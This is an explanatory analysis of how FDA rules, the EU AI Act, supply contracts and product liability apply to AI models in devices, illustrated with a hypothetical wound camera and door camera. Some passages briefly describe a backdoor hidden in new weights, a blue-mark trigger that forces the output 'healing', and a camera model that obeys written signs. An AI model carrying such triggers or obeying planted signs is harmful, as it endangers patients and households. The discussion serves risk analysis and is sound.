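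The law is less clear once a device is on sale. The FDA describes failing to maintain security processes or provide patches as a prohibited act, but doesn't describe a missing SBOM that way. Its power over SBOMs therefore seems to come mainly from controlling which devices reach the market.

US agencies have more freedom when they buy software for their own use. Vought (2026), in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, withdrew two earlier White House memoranda on software security and let each agency decide whether its contracts should require vendors to provide an SBOM on request. Under this policy, an SBOM for a cloud platform should describe the running production environment.

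### AI in the cybersecurity guidance

The FDA's guidance is 60 pages long and mentions AI once, in a statement that the general security objectives also apply to devices containing AI. It doesn't mention AI models, weights or training data. The wound camera's manufacturer has to work out for itself how recommendations for ordinary software apply to a model.

The case for listing the weights in an SBOM is slightly stronger under the US rules than under the EU Act, which defines software as computer code. The FDA cites a definition from NIST, the US standards institute, under which software includes "computer programs and data stored in hardware". Weights on the camera's chip are data stored in hardware. But the FDA cites the definition to explain why section 524B covers programmable chips, so it may not have had models in mind. The definition also gives little support for listing the weights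 of a model on PartCo's servers.

The two support fields would be useful for a model. For example, if the volunteers behind PictureWords have moved on to another project, the manufacturer should record the model as no longer maintained. The FDA considers changes in component support when it compares a new device with an older one, so the manufacturer should expect questions.

The guidance is less suitable for changes to a model. The FDA's examples of changes that are unlikely to affect cybersecurity include an algorithm change that leaves the software's structure and connections alone. Manufacturers can submit much less security documentation for such changes, but must still provide an SBOM. New weights appear to fit this description, even though they could contain a backdoor that the old ones didn't. The FDA considers known security concerns for every change, but this would not cover a backdoor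 that nobody has found.

The FDA warns that a software error may seem acceptable because users encounter it only occasionally, while an attacker could learn to trigger it continuously. Security assessments should therefore consider how easily someone can exploit a flaw, since its past frequency is a poor guide. This advice applies well to AI models. For example, if a small blue mark in the corner of a picture makes a model output "healing", an attacker who could alter the pictures on their way to a hosted model could add the mark to all of them.

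### How a predetermined change control plan works

Section 524B is about security and sets no standard for how well the camera detects infections. The FDA considers detection performance separately, when it reviews whether the device is safe and effective. That review covers a particular version of the model. The manufacturer may want to retrain the model every few months, and filing a new application each time would be slow.

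A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get permission for such changes in advance. The FDA issued guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024 and a new edition on 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review. The current edition is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The process works like this:

1. The manufacturer describes the changes it plans to make.
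2. It writes a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them. The FDA divides the protocol into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will reduce the risks.
4. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application for the device.
5. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without further applications, as long as it follows the protocol.

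Healthcare Dive reports that the FDA has authorised predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) for devices in all three application routes. Changes made under a plan must stay within the device's intended use. McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* adds that the manufacturer may make only the changes described in the plan, and must make them in the way the plan describes. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance includes a flowchart and example scenarios for doubtful cases.

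### A plan for the wound camera

The wound camera's plan might contain the following. Sensitivity is the share of infected wounds that the camera flags, and specificity is the share of uninfected wounds that it reports as healing.

| Part of the plan | Wound camera |
|---|---|
| Planned change | Retrain the model on pictures from more hospitals |
| Data management | Use laboratory results as the correct answers; keep the test pictures separate from the training pictures |
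| Retraining | Start from the same base model and use the same settings |
| Performance evaluation | Sensitivity of at least 90 per cent and specificity of at least 80 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence |
| Update procedures | Release to a few cameras first, inform users, keep the old version available |
| Impact assessment | More false alarms are possible, so a nurse checks each alert |

Suppose the retrained model flags 376 of 400 infected wounds in the test, or 94 per cent. The 95 per cent lower bound on its sensitivity is about 92 per cent, so the model meets the sensitivity requirement. If it also meets the specificity requirement, the manufacturer can release it. If it fails either one, the manufacturer has to keep the old version or try again, and can't lower the requirement on its own. Reading burns as well as surgical wounds would be a new use and need a new application.

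The same 94 per cent would not be enough in a smaller test. If only 50 of the infected wounds were on dark skin and the model flagged 47 of them, the lower bound for that group would be about 85 per cent. A plan with only an overall limit for all patients would still allow the release. A better plan would set a limit for each important group and require enough test pictures to check it.

The plan should also restrict repeated attempts. A model whose true sensitivity is exactly 90 per cent has up to a 5 per cent chance of passing the sensitivity test by luck. If the manufacturer trained ten such models and tested each on new pictures, the chance that at least one passed could be as high as

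$$1-0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

Reusing the same test pictures causes a different problem, because the manufacturer could gradually adjust the model to them. Either way, the manufacturer could follow a loosely written protocol and still release a model that performs worse than its test results suggest.

### The plan as a promise about behaviour

Even so, the plan is far more useful than an SBOM entry stating that a model "may make mistakes", because it sets a numerical minimum for future versions and specifies how the manufacturer must test them. In the smart-home framework, by contrast, a manufacturer could replace the door camera's model without changing the camera's security contract.

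The promise covers only average performance in the stated use, not performance for any particular patient. It also gives little protection against the blue mark unless the protocol includes tests with deliberately altered pictures.

Such a plan is possible because the wound camera gives only one of two answers, and a laboratory can establish which was right. If patients could ask the camera anything about their wound, the manufacturer would have to define acceptable answers to questions it hadn't anticipated, which would be no easier than specifying a correct description of a visitor.

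A manufacturer can still use a general-purpose model for a narrow task. Ordinary code could accept only the two permitted answers and treat any other output as a possible infection. The manufacturer would then need to test only how well the model chooses between the two, but would have to repeat the tests after any change to the model, even one meant for other tasks.

### When the model belongs to someone else

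The manufacturer can follow its plan only if it controls when the model changes. Suppliers of hosted models sometimes replace them without notice. If PartCo replaced the wound camera's model this way, the new model would reach patients without going through the protocol. The change would fall outside the plan even if the new model were better.

US rules give the manufacturer a reason to prevent this. Since February 2026, the FDA's quality rules have incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard that requires device makers to ensure that suppliers meet their requirements. The manufacturer could require PartCo to keep a fixed version available and give notice before withdrawing it. What the manufacturer can promise about the camera then depends on the arrangement:

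| Arrangement | What the manufacturer can promise |
|---|---|
| It stores the weights and retrains the model itself | Every version passes the tests before release |
| It stores the weights, and PartCo sends new versions | Every version that it accepts passes the tests |
| PartCo hosts a fixed version and gives notice of changes | The tested version stays in use until PartCo withdraws it |
| PartCo hosts the model and can change it at any time | Only that the model passed when last tested |

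The FDA recommends that applications explain how the manufacturer could update or replace a third-party component if support ends. The manufacturer should also keep the necessary licences for as long as it supports the device, and prepare for the supplier going out of business. One option is to place the source code in escrow, which means leaving a copy with an independent party.

Besides the source code, the manufacturer would need the model's weights to keep the camera working, and the training data and settings to retrain the model in the same way. If PartCo closed, cameras with stored weights would continue to work, but those that relied on PartCo's servers would stop giving results. The FDA recommends that manufacturers specify how well each part of a device can function when it loses its connection. A camera that relies on the servers might only be able to tell patients to call a nurse.

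Replacing the model with another supplier's would be harder than replacing a library. The new model might reach the same sensitivity but miss different infections. A plan for retraining PictureWords would not cover the replacement. The manufacturer could try to include a change of supplier in the original plan, but would have to convince the FDA that the protocol was adequate for a model the manufacturer hadn't chosen yet.

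### What hospitals and patients can find out

The FDA publishes a summary of every device it clears or approves, but *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* notes that these summaries may lack information that particular readers need. It also cites van Leeuwen and colleagues, who studied 100 AI products on the European market and found peer-reviewed information on performance for only 36. Half of those 36 showed at least some potential clinical impact.

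*A trustworthy AI reality-check* scored the available documentation for 14 medical AI products on intended use, development, ethics, validation and warnings about deployment. The most transparent product, Vara, scored 60.9 per cent, and the least transparent, SenseCare Lung, scored 6.4 per cent.

| Information | Products that disclosed it, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| What goes in and what comes out | 14 |
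| Summary of the method | 7 |
| Where the training data came from | 5 |
| Number of examples in each class | 5 |
| When the training data was collected | 3 |
| How people labelled the data | 3 |

These scores measure disclosure, so a product with a low score could still work well. Neither study surveyed FDA summaries, and 14 products are too few to represent the market. But a hospital would need the missing details to judge whether a result applies to its own patients. A summary of the wound camera could truthfully report 94 per cent sensitivity without mentioning that nearly all the training pictures came from one hospital, or that few showed dark skin.

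## The EU AI Act and what model developers must tell product makers

The wound camera's manufacturer can publish only what it knows about the model inside, and much of that has to come from the companies that made the model. The EU's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) requires some model developers to give documentation to businesses that build on their models.

The Act regulates models and systems separately. PictureWords is a model, while the door camera, which combines a model with a program, a lens and a connection to a lock, is an AI system. The Act defines a "provider" as a party that develops a model or system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. ModelCo is therefore the provider of a model, and the manufacturer is the provider of a system. PartCo, which altered the model and resold it, doesn't fit either role well.

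### Whether PictureWords is a general-purpose model

The documentation duties apply only to general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. In non-binding guidelines on the duties of model providers, the European Commission (2025) gives a rough test. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. For some large language models, developers can estimate the number of operations as

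$$C \approx 6 \cdot P \cdot D$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters (roughly, weights) and $D$ the number of tokens in the training data. Suppose PictureWords has 2 billion parameters and ModelCo trained it on 10 trillion tokens. The estimate is 6 × (2 × 10⁹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²³, just above the line. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 per cent, so the true figure could also be just below it.

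A model can pass the numerical test and still be too narrow to count as a general-purpose model. One of the Commission's examples is a model that took 10²⁴ operations to train but can only transcribe speech. If PictureWords can only write captions, ModelCo could make the same argument and would owe the manufacturer no documentation. If PictureWords also answers questions about pictures and follows written instructions, it is probably a general-purpose model, and the rest of this example assumes so.

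### The eleven items in Annex XII

The duty itself is in the European Union's *Art. 53 AI Act Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Under paragraph 1(b), the developer must write documentation for companies that intend to integrate the model into their AI systems, keep it up to date and make it available to them. This applies whether or not the finished product is high-risk. The European Commission's *Annex XII* page gives the minimum contents, which for PictureWords might look like this:

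| Item | Possible entry | What it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| 1(a) Intended tasks and suitable types of AI system | Describes images; for consumer apps | Intended behaviour |
| 1(b) Acceptable use policies | Not for controlling access to buildings | Intended behaviour |
| 1(c) Release date and distribution methods | October 2025, by download | Identifying the model |
| 1(d) Interaction with outside hardware or software | Returns text to the program that runs it | Intended behaviour |
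| 1(e) Versions of relevant software | Version 4 of the loading program | Identifying the model |
| 1(f) Architecture and number of parameters | Transformer, 2 billion | Identifying the model |
| 1(g) Type and format of inputs and outputs | Picture in, text out | Intended behaviour |
| 1(h) Licence | ModelCo's licence | Terms of use |
| 2(a) Technical means for integration | Instructions, memory needed | Intended behaviour |
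| 2(b) Format and maximum size of inputs and outputs | One picture in, 200 tokens out | Intended behaviour |
| 2(c) Training, testing and validation data | Public web pictures, filtered for duplicates | Checking a claim |

The items in Annex XII that help identify a model are weaker than those in the voluntary G7 list. They don't include a hash, or even the model's name and version. A manufacturer that has only the information listed in Annex XII can't prove that the documentation describes the file it received.

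Most of the items describe the model's intended behaviour but not how often it is correct. They can still help a manufacturer avoid a bad design. If ModelCo's policy excludes access control, a manufacturer that connects the model to a lock knows that ModelCo does not support that use.

Only item 2(c) helps the manufacturer much in checking a claim. The manufacturer might learn from it, for example, that ModelCo tested the model on street scenes in daylight. The annex doesn't require the developer to share the test results with the manufacturer. Under Article 53(1)(a), a developer with full duties must record the model's evaluation results in separate technical documentation, which it provides on request to national authorities and the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models), but not to integrators.

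The manufacturer's best argument for getting more information is the rule's purpose. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the documentation must enable integrators to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own obligations. The eleven items are only a minimum, so a developer that knows its model confuses orange jackets with courier uniforms would struggle to justify omitting that. However, a developer can't disclose faults it hasn't found, and the duty is subject to the protection of trade secrets.

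The rules are also weak on updates. The Commission's guidelines treat everything the developer does to a model after the start of its main training as part of the same model's life. If ModelCo retrained a hosted version and replaced its weights, the new version would still count as the same model. ModelCo would have to keep the documentation up to date, but Annex XII doesn't require it to notify anyone of the change.

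### The code of practice and its form

Developers can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Its documentation rules are in the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), which comes with a form that developers may fill in. The law firm AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists the form's eight topics. They sort much like the items in Annex XII:

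| What a reader learns | Topics in the form |
|---|---|
| Which model it is, and on what terms | General information; model properties; distribution and licences |
| What it is for | Use |
| How the developer made and tested it | Training process; training, testing and validation data |
| What it cost to make and run | Computing resources; energy consumption |

The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* marks each entry as intended for the AI Office, national authorities or integrators. Developers should give integrators their entries without waiting for a request, while authorities get theirs only if the AI Office asks. A completed form can therefore contain much more than an integrator sees.

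Some entries also require very little information. In Dastra's online version of the form, the developer can answer the question about acceptable use by linking to its policy or stating that it has none.

The code's procedure for follow-up questions is more useful to a manufacturer than the form. Developers that sign the code must publish contact details. If an integrator needs more information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations or to comply with the Act, the developer must provide it within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances and subject to trade secret protections. For example, a manufacturer could explain that its camera opens a door and ask how the model reacts to written signs.

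Signatories must also protect the documentation from unintended changes and keep earlier versions until ten years after the model went on the market. Old versions could help the manufacturer establish what ModelCo had disclosed at the time of a wrongful unlocking. The code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act.

A developer that doesn't sign must show another way that it meets its duties. The Commission warns that such developers may receive more requests for information. Non-signatories also haven't agreed to the 14-day limit, so an integrator choosing between two similar models has a practical reason to prefer the signatory's.

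### What an open-source release leaves out

ModelCo doesn't have to provide the Annex XII documentation if PictureWords qualifies as free and open-source. The exemption also frees developers from preparing technical documentation for authorities and, if they are outside the EU, from appointing a representative there. It doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations.

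To qualify, ModelCo must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use, and the licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. By the Commission's reading, a licence would not qualify if it banned commercial use or required a separate licence above a certain number of users. ModelCo could restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety or fundamental rights, provided the restriction is proportionate. It couldn't charge for access, or require personal data unless the data is strictly necessary for the model's security.

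An exempt developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. The information on use must also cover the model's capabilities and limitations, which Annex XII doesn't list as items. The manufacturer could learn as much about these from an exempt model's public page as from a private document.

Article 53(1)(b) no longer entitles the manufacturer to details of how ModelCo selected and filtered its data, or to documentation that ModelCo keeps up to date, and the code's 14-day procedure doesn't apply. The manufacturer has the weights and can run its own tests, but those won't reveal what was in the training data.

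### When a fine-tuner takes on the developer's duties

PartCo changed PictureWords, so the manufacturer might expect documentation from PartCo as well. The Commission's view is that a company which modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change to its generality, capabilities or systemic risk is significant. As a rough test, the modification must use more than a third of the computing that went into training the original:

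$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{original}}$$

For PictureWords, a third is 4 × 10²² operations. Suppose PartCo fine-tuned it on 100,000 porch pictures, each worth about 1,000 tokens with its description, and went through them three times. That makes 3 × 10⁸ tokens, so the fine-tuning took about

$$6 \times (2 \times 10^{9}) \times (3 \times 10^{8}) = 3.6 \times 10^{18}$$

operations, or 0.003 per cent of the original training. PartCo would have to do about 11,000 times as much before it reached the threshold. Compressing the finished file involves little or no training, so it adds almost nothing to the total.

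PartCo may not know how much computing ModelCo used, because Annex XII doesn't require ModelCo to tell integrators. If PartCo can't estimate it either, the Commission substitutes fixed values:

| Original model | Threshold if its training compute is unknown |
|---|---|
| General-purpose model | A third of 10²³, about 3.3 × 10²² |
| General-purpose model with systemic risk | A third of 10²⁵, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

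For PictureWords, the fixed threshold is close to the real one. For a model that took 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train, the real threshold would be 3 × 10²⁴, about 90 times the fixed one. A company that fine-tunes large models therefore has good reason to find out how many operations it took to train the original model.

When the Commission published the guidelines in July 2025, it expected few modifications to pass the test. Cursor's Composer 2 might be an exception because, by Cursor's figures, its additional training used about three times as much computing as training the base model, or nine times the threshold. Those figures may be too high for this purpose, since for models without systemic risk the Commission counts only computing that directly updates the weights. But if the Commission's count would be even roughly similar, Cursor would be considered the provider of the modified model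 in the EU.

A fine-tuner above the threshold has to document only its modification, including the new training data. Its copyright policy and summary of training content also cover only the data it added. The manufacturer would receive one set of documents on PictureWords and another on PartCo's changes, and might still have no description of how the combined model behaves. If the original model has systemic risk, the modified version counts as having it too, and the fine-tuner must notify the Commission and meet the additional duties for such models.

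When a modification falls below the threshold, Article 53 leaves a gap in documentation in the middle of the camera's supply chain. ModelCo has to document PictureWords, which is not the file in the camera, but PartCo doesn't have to document PorchWords. The test measures how much work went into a modification, so one that changes the model's behaviour a lot can still fall below the threshold.

A company can also take on a developer's duties without training a model. Suppose ModelCo is outside the EU and clearly excludes any use of PictureWords on the EU market. If the manufacturer builds the model into a camera and sells the camera there anyway, the Commission considers the manufacturer the provider of the model. The manufacturer would then have to document how ModelCo trained it.

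### When the camera would be high-risk

The Act places its strictest duties on high-risk systems, which include some safety components of regulated products and the uses listed in Annex III. AI falls into the first group when it is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU product laws, or is itself such a product, and the product must undergo a conformity assessment by an outside body.

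*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, narrowed both conditions. AI that serves only convenience, automation or user assistance is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An outside assessment doesn't count if the product needs it solely because of risks other than those to health and safety, such as radio interference. By that logic, an assessment required only for cybersecurity probably wouldn't count either.

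The unlocking camera might meet the first condition, because a wrong description could let a violent stranger into the home. It would probably fail the second, because an ordinary door camera doesn't usually need an outside health and safety assessment. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (May 2026) say that many smart-home appliances are not expected to be high-risk. The law firm Slaughter and May's *A look at the Annex 1 and 3 EU AI Act guidelines* stresses that this applies to most of these appliances, not all.

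Annex III is the more likely route to high-risk status for a door camera, because it covers some uses of biometric data. According to the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's draft places remote identification, emotion recognition and categorisation by ethnic origin in the high-risk area. It excludes identification in which the person knowingly takes part, such as at a door sensor.

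| Version of the product | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Camera that only sends alerts | Very probably not |
| Camera that opens the lock for couriers | Probably not, unless the product needs an outside health-and-safety assessment |
| Camera that recognises residents who step up to it to be let in | Probably not |
| Camera that identifies passers-by from their faces | Yes |
| Camera that reports visitors' emotions or ethnic origin | Yes |
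| Wound camera sold in the EU | Yes, if medical-device law requires an outside assessment |

Several of these products could contain the same copy of PorchWords and still be classified differently, because the classification depends largely on what the manufacturer intends the system to do. This is difficult to apply to PorchWords because it describes people freely, and might write "an angry man at the door" although nobody designed it to recognise emotions. An occasional sentence like that probably wouldn't make the camera high-risk, but the manufacturer should not advertise that the camera warns of angry visitors.

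The manufacturer also cannot easily avoid the rules by dividing the product. Hogan Lovells, another law firm, reads the draft as discouraging providers from separating out components that contribute to a high-risk function, while leaving some room to separate purely procedural or preparatory ones.

### Article 25 and the written agreement

A manufacturer that develops a high-risk camera and sells it under its own name is the provider from the start. The European Commission's *Article 25* page sets out when a company becomes the provider of a system that someone else made:

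- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

A separate rule covers AI safety components in products such as medical devices. The manufacturer counts as the AI's provider if it sells the AI with the product under its own name, or puts the AI into service under that name after the product is sold.

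When one of the three listed changes occurs, the original provider must help the new one. Since the July 2026 amendments, this help explicitly includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, where relevant. Suppose PartCo sells PorchWords Cloud as a finished system for describing parcels, and the manufacturer adapts it to identify passers-by. PartCo would have to disclose that the system often fails on orange jackets, which is far more specific than anything in Annex XII. But PartCo can avoid this duty by clearly specifying in advance that customers may not turn the system into a high-risk one, and most cautious suppliers will probably do so.

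Paragraph 4 applies to suppliers more generally. The provider of a high-risk system and a third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for it must specify, in a written agreement, the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The amendments added the words "AI model". CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a think-tank report published shortly before the amendments passed, had already interpreted "components" as including models.

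Paragraph 4 could close the gap that the fine-tuning threshold leaves, because it applies to PartCo however little computing power PartCo used. For a camera that identifies passers-by, the agreement could cover error rates for different groups of people, the hash of the tested file, access for the manufacturer's own tests and notice before any change to the weights. But paragraph 4 sets no minimum contents for the agreement, so PartCo could offer much less and argue that the manufacturer needs no more.

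The AI Office may publish free, voluntary model contract terms for these agreements. They would help a small manufacturer that doesn't know what to request, but PartCo could reject them.

The open-source exception in paragraph 4 is narrower than the one in Article 53. It covers suppliers of public tools and components under an open-source licence, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. ModelCo could therefore be exempt from the Annex XII documentation and still need a written agreement if PictureWords is built into a high-risk camera. Paragraph 4 isn't limited to direct suppliers, so this requirement might apply even though the manufacturer bought the model from PartCo. A volunteer project is unlikely to sign agreements with everyone who downloads its weights, and Article 25 includes no procedure for the manufacturer to follow if the project refuses.

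### What the manufacturer can demand

| Camera | From ModelCo | From PartCo |
|---|---|---|
| Not high-risk | Annex XII documentation; answers within 14 days if ModelCo signed the code | Nothing under these rules, unless PartCo passed the fine-tuning threshold |
| Not high-risk, and PictureWords qualifies as open-source | Only what ModelCo has to publish | The same |
| High-risk | The same documentation, if ModelCo isn't exempt; arguably also a written agreement | A written agreement |
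| High-risk because the manufacturer changed the purpose of PartCo's finished system | The same | Also known failure modes, documentation and test access, unless PartCo ruled out high-risk uses |

For the ordinary unlocking camera, the manufacturer can demand almost nothing from the company that supplied the model. It is also unclear whether the Cyber Resilience Act entitles the manufacturer to information from PartCo.

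### Dates and enforcement

The July 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk duties, including Article 25, to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where product laws already give equivalent protection, and it can limit Article 25 in those cases. The wound camera's manufacturer might then have to rely on medical-device law instead of a written agreement under the AI Act.

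A manufacturer that lawfully sells at least one unit of a high-risk camera before the date can keep selling the same type afterwards without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. The Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, applies its dates to each unit. The amendments don't specify whether new weights count as a significant design change, which matters for a camera whose casing and code may stay the same for years.

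The duties have applied to model developers since 2 August 2025, although developers with models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require a developer to reduce risks or recall the model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

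An integrator can complain to the AI Office if a developer breaks the rules, but must give reasons for the complaint. The manufacturer could do this if ModelCo refused to supply its Annex XII documentation. It couldn't complain about PartCo this way, because PartCo doesn't provide a general-purpose model.

### Too little information or too many possible uses

CERRE observes that supply chains are often far more complex and dynamic than the roles in the Act. In PartCo's case, for example, the company that knows most about the camera's model has the fewest duties to explain it. Integrators can also object that a developer could complete all eleven items in Annex XII without disclosing an error rate.

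Developers answer that they can't foresee what others will do with a general-purpose model. ModelCo, for example, had no reason to test whether PictureWords could tell couriers from burglars. The Commission accepts part of this argument. It concedes in its guidelines that nobody can list precisely which tasks a model must be able to perform to count as general-purpose, and that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change systemic risk.

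This is a strong reason not to make ModelCo guarantee the camera's descriptions, but a much weaker reason to withhold test results that the developer has already recorded for the authorities, since sharing them requires no prediction. Protecting trade secrets might justify removing some details, but hardly all the error rates.

The code's follow-up procedure is a sensible compromise, because the integrator describes the use and the developer only has to answer questions about it. But the developer doesn't have to run new tests to answer them. If the manufacturer asks how often PictureWords mistakes an orange jacket for a courier's uniform, ModelCo can truthfully reply that it has never measured this.

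## Supply agreements and product liability

ModelCo could agree to pay for losses caused when PictureWords mistakes an orange jacket for a courier's uniform, even if it has never measured how often that happens. The door camera's manufacturer could ask PartCo for the same promise in their supply agreement. But widely used terms for open-weight and hosted models leave most losses with the customer.

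### What suppliers promise

Many open-weight models come with the Apache License 2.0, a general open-source licence from January 2004. Users get the model "as is", without any warranty, and must decide for themselves whether it suits their purpose.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* govern business customers' use of its hosted models. ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms, summarises the version that took effect on 17 June 2025. The table compares that version with the Apache licence. An indemnity is a promise to cover legal claims against another party.

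| | Apache License 2.0 | Anthropic's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | None, unless the law requires it or a contributor has agreed to it in writing | Direct losses, up to the fees of the past 12 months; no lost profits or data |
| Indemnity | None from the developer | Each side covers the other for some intellectual-property claims, outside the cap |
| Changes | Nobody has to supply updates, but users can keep the version they have | Anthropic may suspend the service without liability, and change prices 30 days after posting them |

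Neither agreement would help the manufacturer much after a wrongful unlocking. An indemnity for intellectual property could help if a photographer sued over copied pictures, but it wouldn't cover a burglary. The cap also limits what the manufacturer can recover. Suppose the manufacturer pays PartCo €60,000 a year for PorchWords Cloud under a similar clause, then has to pay 100 households €900 each. It would lose €90,000 and could recover at most €60,000, and only if the agreement treats those payments as direct losses.

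OpenAI's *Service Terms* offer beta services "as-is", without warranties, and exclude them from OpenAI's indemnities. A manufacturer that plans to connect a model to a lock, for example, should therefore check whether the model is still in beta.

OpenAI's business terms let customers end the agreement if the service gets materially worse. In the version that ConductAtlas captured on 19 August 2026, a customer notified of such a change has five business days to decide whether to end the agreement, and must then give 30 days' notice. That is very little time to choose and test a new model for cameras already on people's doors. The clause also depends on the customer being notified, so it is of little use against unannounced changes.

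The Apache licence lets companies further along the chain promise more. PartCo could sell the manufacturer a warranty for PorchWords, but only on its own behalf. If someone made a claim against ModelCo because of that warranty, PartCo would have to cover ModelCo's costs.

### Parts designed before their use is known

Carmakers also buy parts from suppliers that didn't know where the parts would end up. Their cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, published in August 2021, has a procedure for what it calls a component out of context:

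1. The supplier writes down its assumptions about the component's use and surroundings, including its outside connections.
2. It bases the component's security requirements on those assumptions.
3. The buyer checks that the assumptions and the supplier's security claims hold in its own vehicle.

As with assume-guarantee contracts, a supplier can turn a promise that is hard to keep into an assumption, but here the buyer has to confirm the assumption before relying on the part.

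Under the standard, the two companies also divide the security work in a cybersecurity interface agreement, which records who does each task, what information they share and whom to contact. The standard's sample template shows who is responsible for a task, who approves it, who supports it, and whom the companies must inform or consult.

ISO/SAE 21434 doesn't apply to door cameras, and it covers security rather than accuracy. But its method is easy to adapt. A short statement for PictureWords might contain these lines:

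| Line | Could ModelCo sign it? |
|---|---|
| The file has this hash, and these test results belong to it | Yes |
| The model scored 95 per cent on a named set of street pictures | Yes, once it has run the test |
| We assume that no device acts on a description without another check | Yes, but the manufacturer has to confirm it |
| We will pass on confirmed attacks within five days, until 2031 | Yes, if it has the staff; a volunteer project probably wouldn't |
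| The model contains no backdoor | No; it can only list the scans it ran |
| The fine-tuned and compressed version behaves like the original | No; PartCo has to test that file |
| The model never describes a burglar as a courier | No; nobody can test every visitor |

The assumption in the third line may be the most valuable part of the statement. A maker whose camera only sends alerts can confirm it. If the camera unlocks the door on the description alone, the maker can't confirm it and, before anyone bought the camera, would have to add a delivery code, remove the unlock function or find a supplier willing to drop the assumption.

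PartCo and the manufacturer could then divide the remaining work:

| Task | PartCo | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Test the compressed file | Responsible | Receives the results |
| Test how the camera and lock respond to signs | Supports | Responsible |
| Replace the weights | Gives 30 days' notice | Approves the new version |
| Investigate an attack | Supplies its records within a day | Responsible |

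*The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), by the law firm Matheson, similarly advises makers of connected medical products to establish who can change each safety-critical digital element, who reviews its performance and who decides when to act. They should then write contracts that support this division of responsibilities. For a high-risk camera, the written agreement that Article 25 of the AI Act requires could set out the same division.

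### Liability without a promise

The household has signed none of these agreements. Its main protection is product liability, which requires a manufacturer to compensate people harmed by a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful and promised nothing. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In the recitals, the European Union explains that the test concerns what the public at large may expect, and that a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A court therefore doesn't need a specification for a model to judge the product that contains it. For example, it can decide whether the public may expect a camera not to open the door to a stranger with a sign, without deciding the correct description of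 every visitor.

The Directive covers software, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. It treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers but excludes mere information, such as e-books and source code. It is again unclear whether model weights count as software or information. The question matters less here than under the Cyber Resilience Act, because a "component" can be any intangible item that is part of a product. PartCo could therefore hardly avoid liability by arguing that model weights aren't software.

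A hosted model is also easier to classify. A digital service counts as a component if the product needs it for one of its functions and the manufacturer has integrated it or agreed to its supply. PorchWords Cloud meets this test even if PartCo sells the same service to everyone, although it would then probably fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act's product rules.

Some products keep learning after they are sold, for example from their owners' corrections. Courts must take this ability into account. According to the European Union, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes, so the unpredictability of an output is a weak excuse.

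Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. They can't if the cause is software, an update, a missing safety update or a connected service within their control. If PartCo replaces the hosted model overnight and the new one obeys signs, the manufacturer is still liable.

People have three years to sue once they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Claims normally expire ten years after the product went on the market. Substantially modifying the product restarts the ten years, and the European Union says an update or an AI system's continuous learning can count as a substantial modification.

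### Where the new rules apply

The Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It originally covered only products placed on the market "after 9 December", while the 1985 rules covered only those from before that date, so a camera first supplied on 9 December would have fallen under neither. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed this gap in May by changing the wording to "after 8 December". Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* notes that a substantial modification or update after the start date may bring an older product under the new rules.

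EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), published in early November, found that only Hungary and Croatia had finished. Twelve more had started, and the other 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress.

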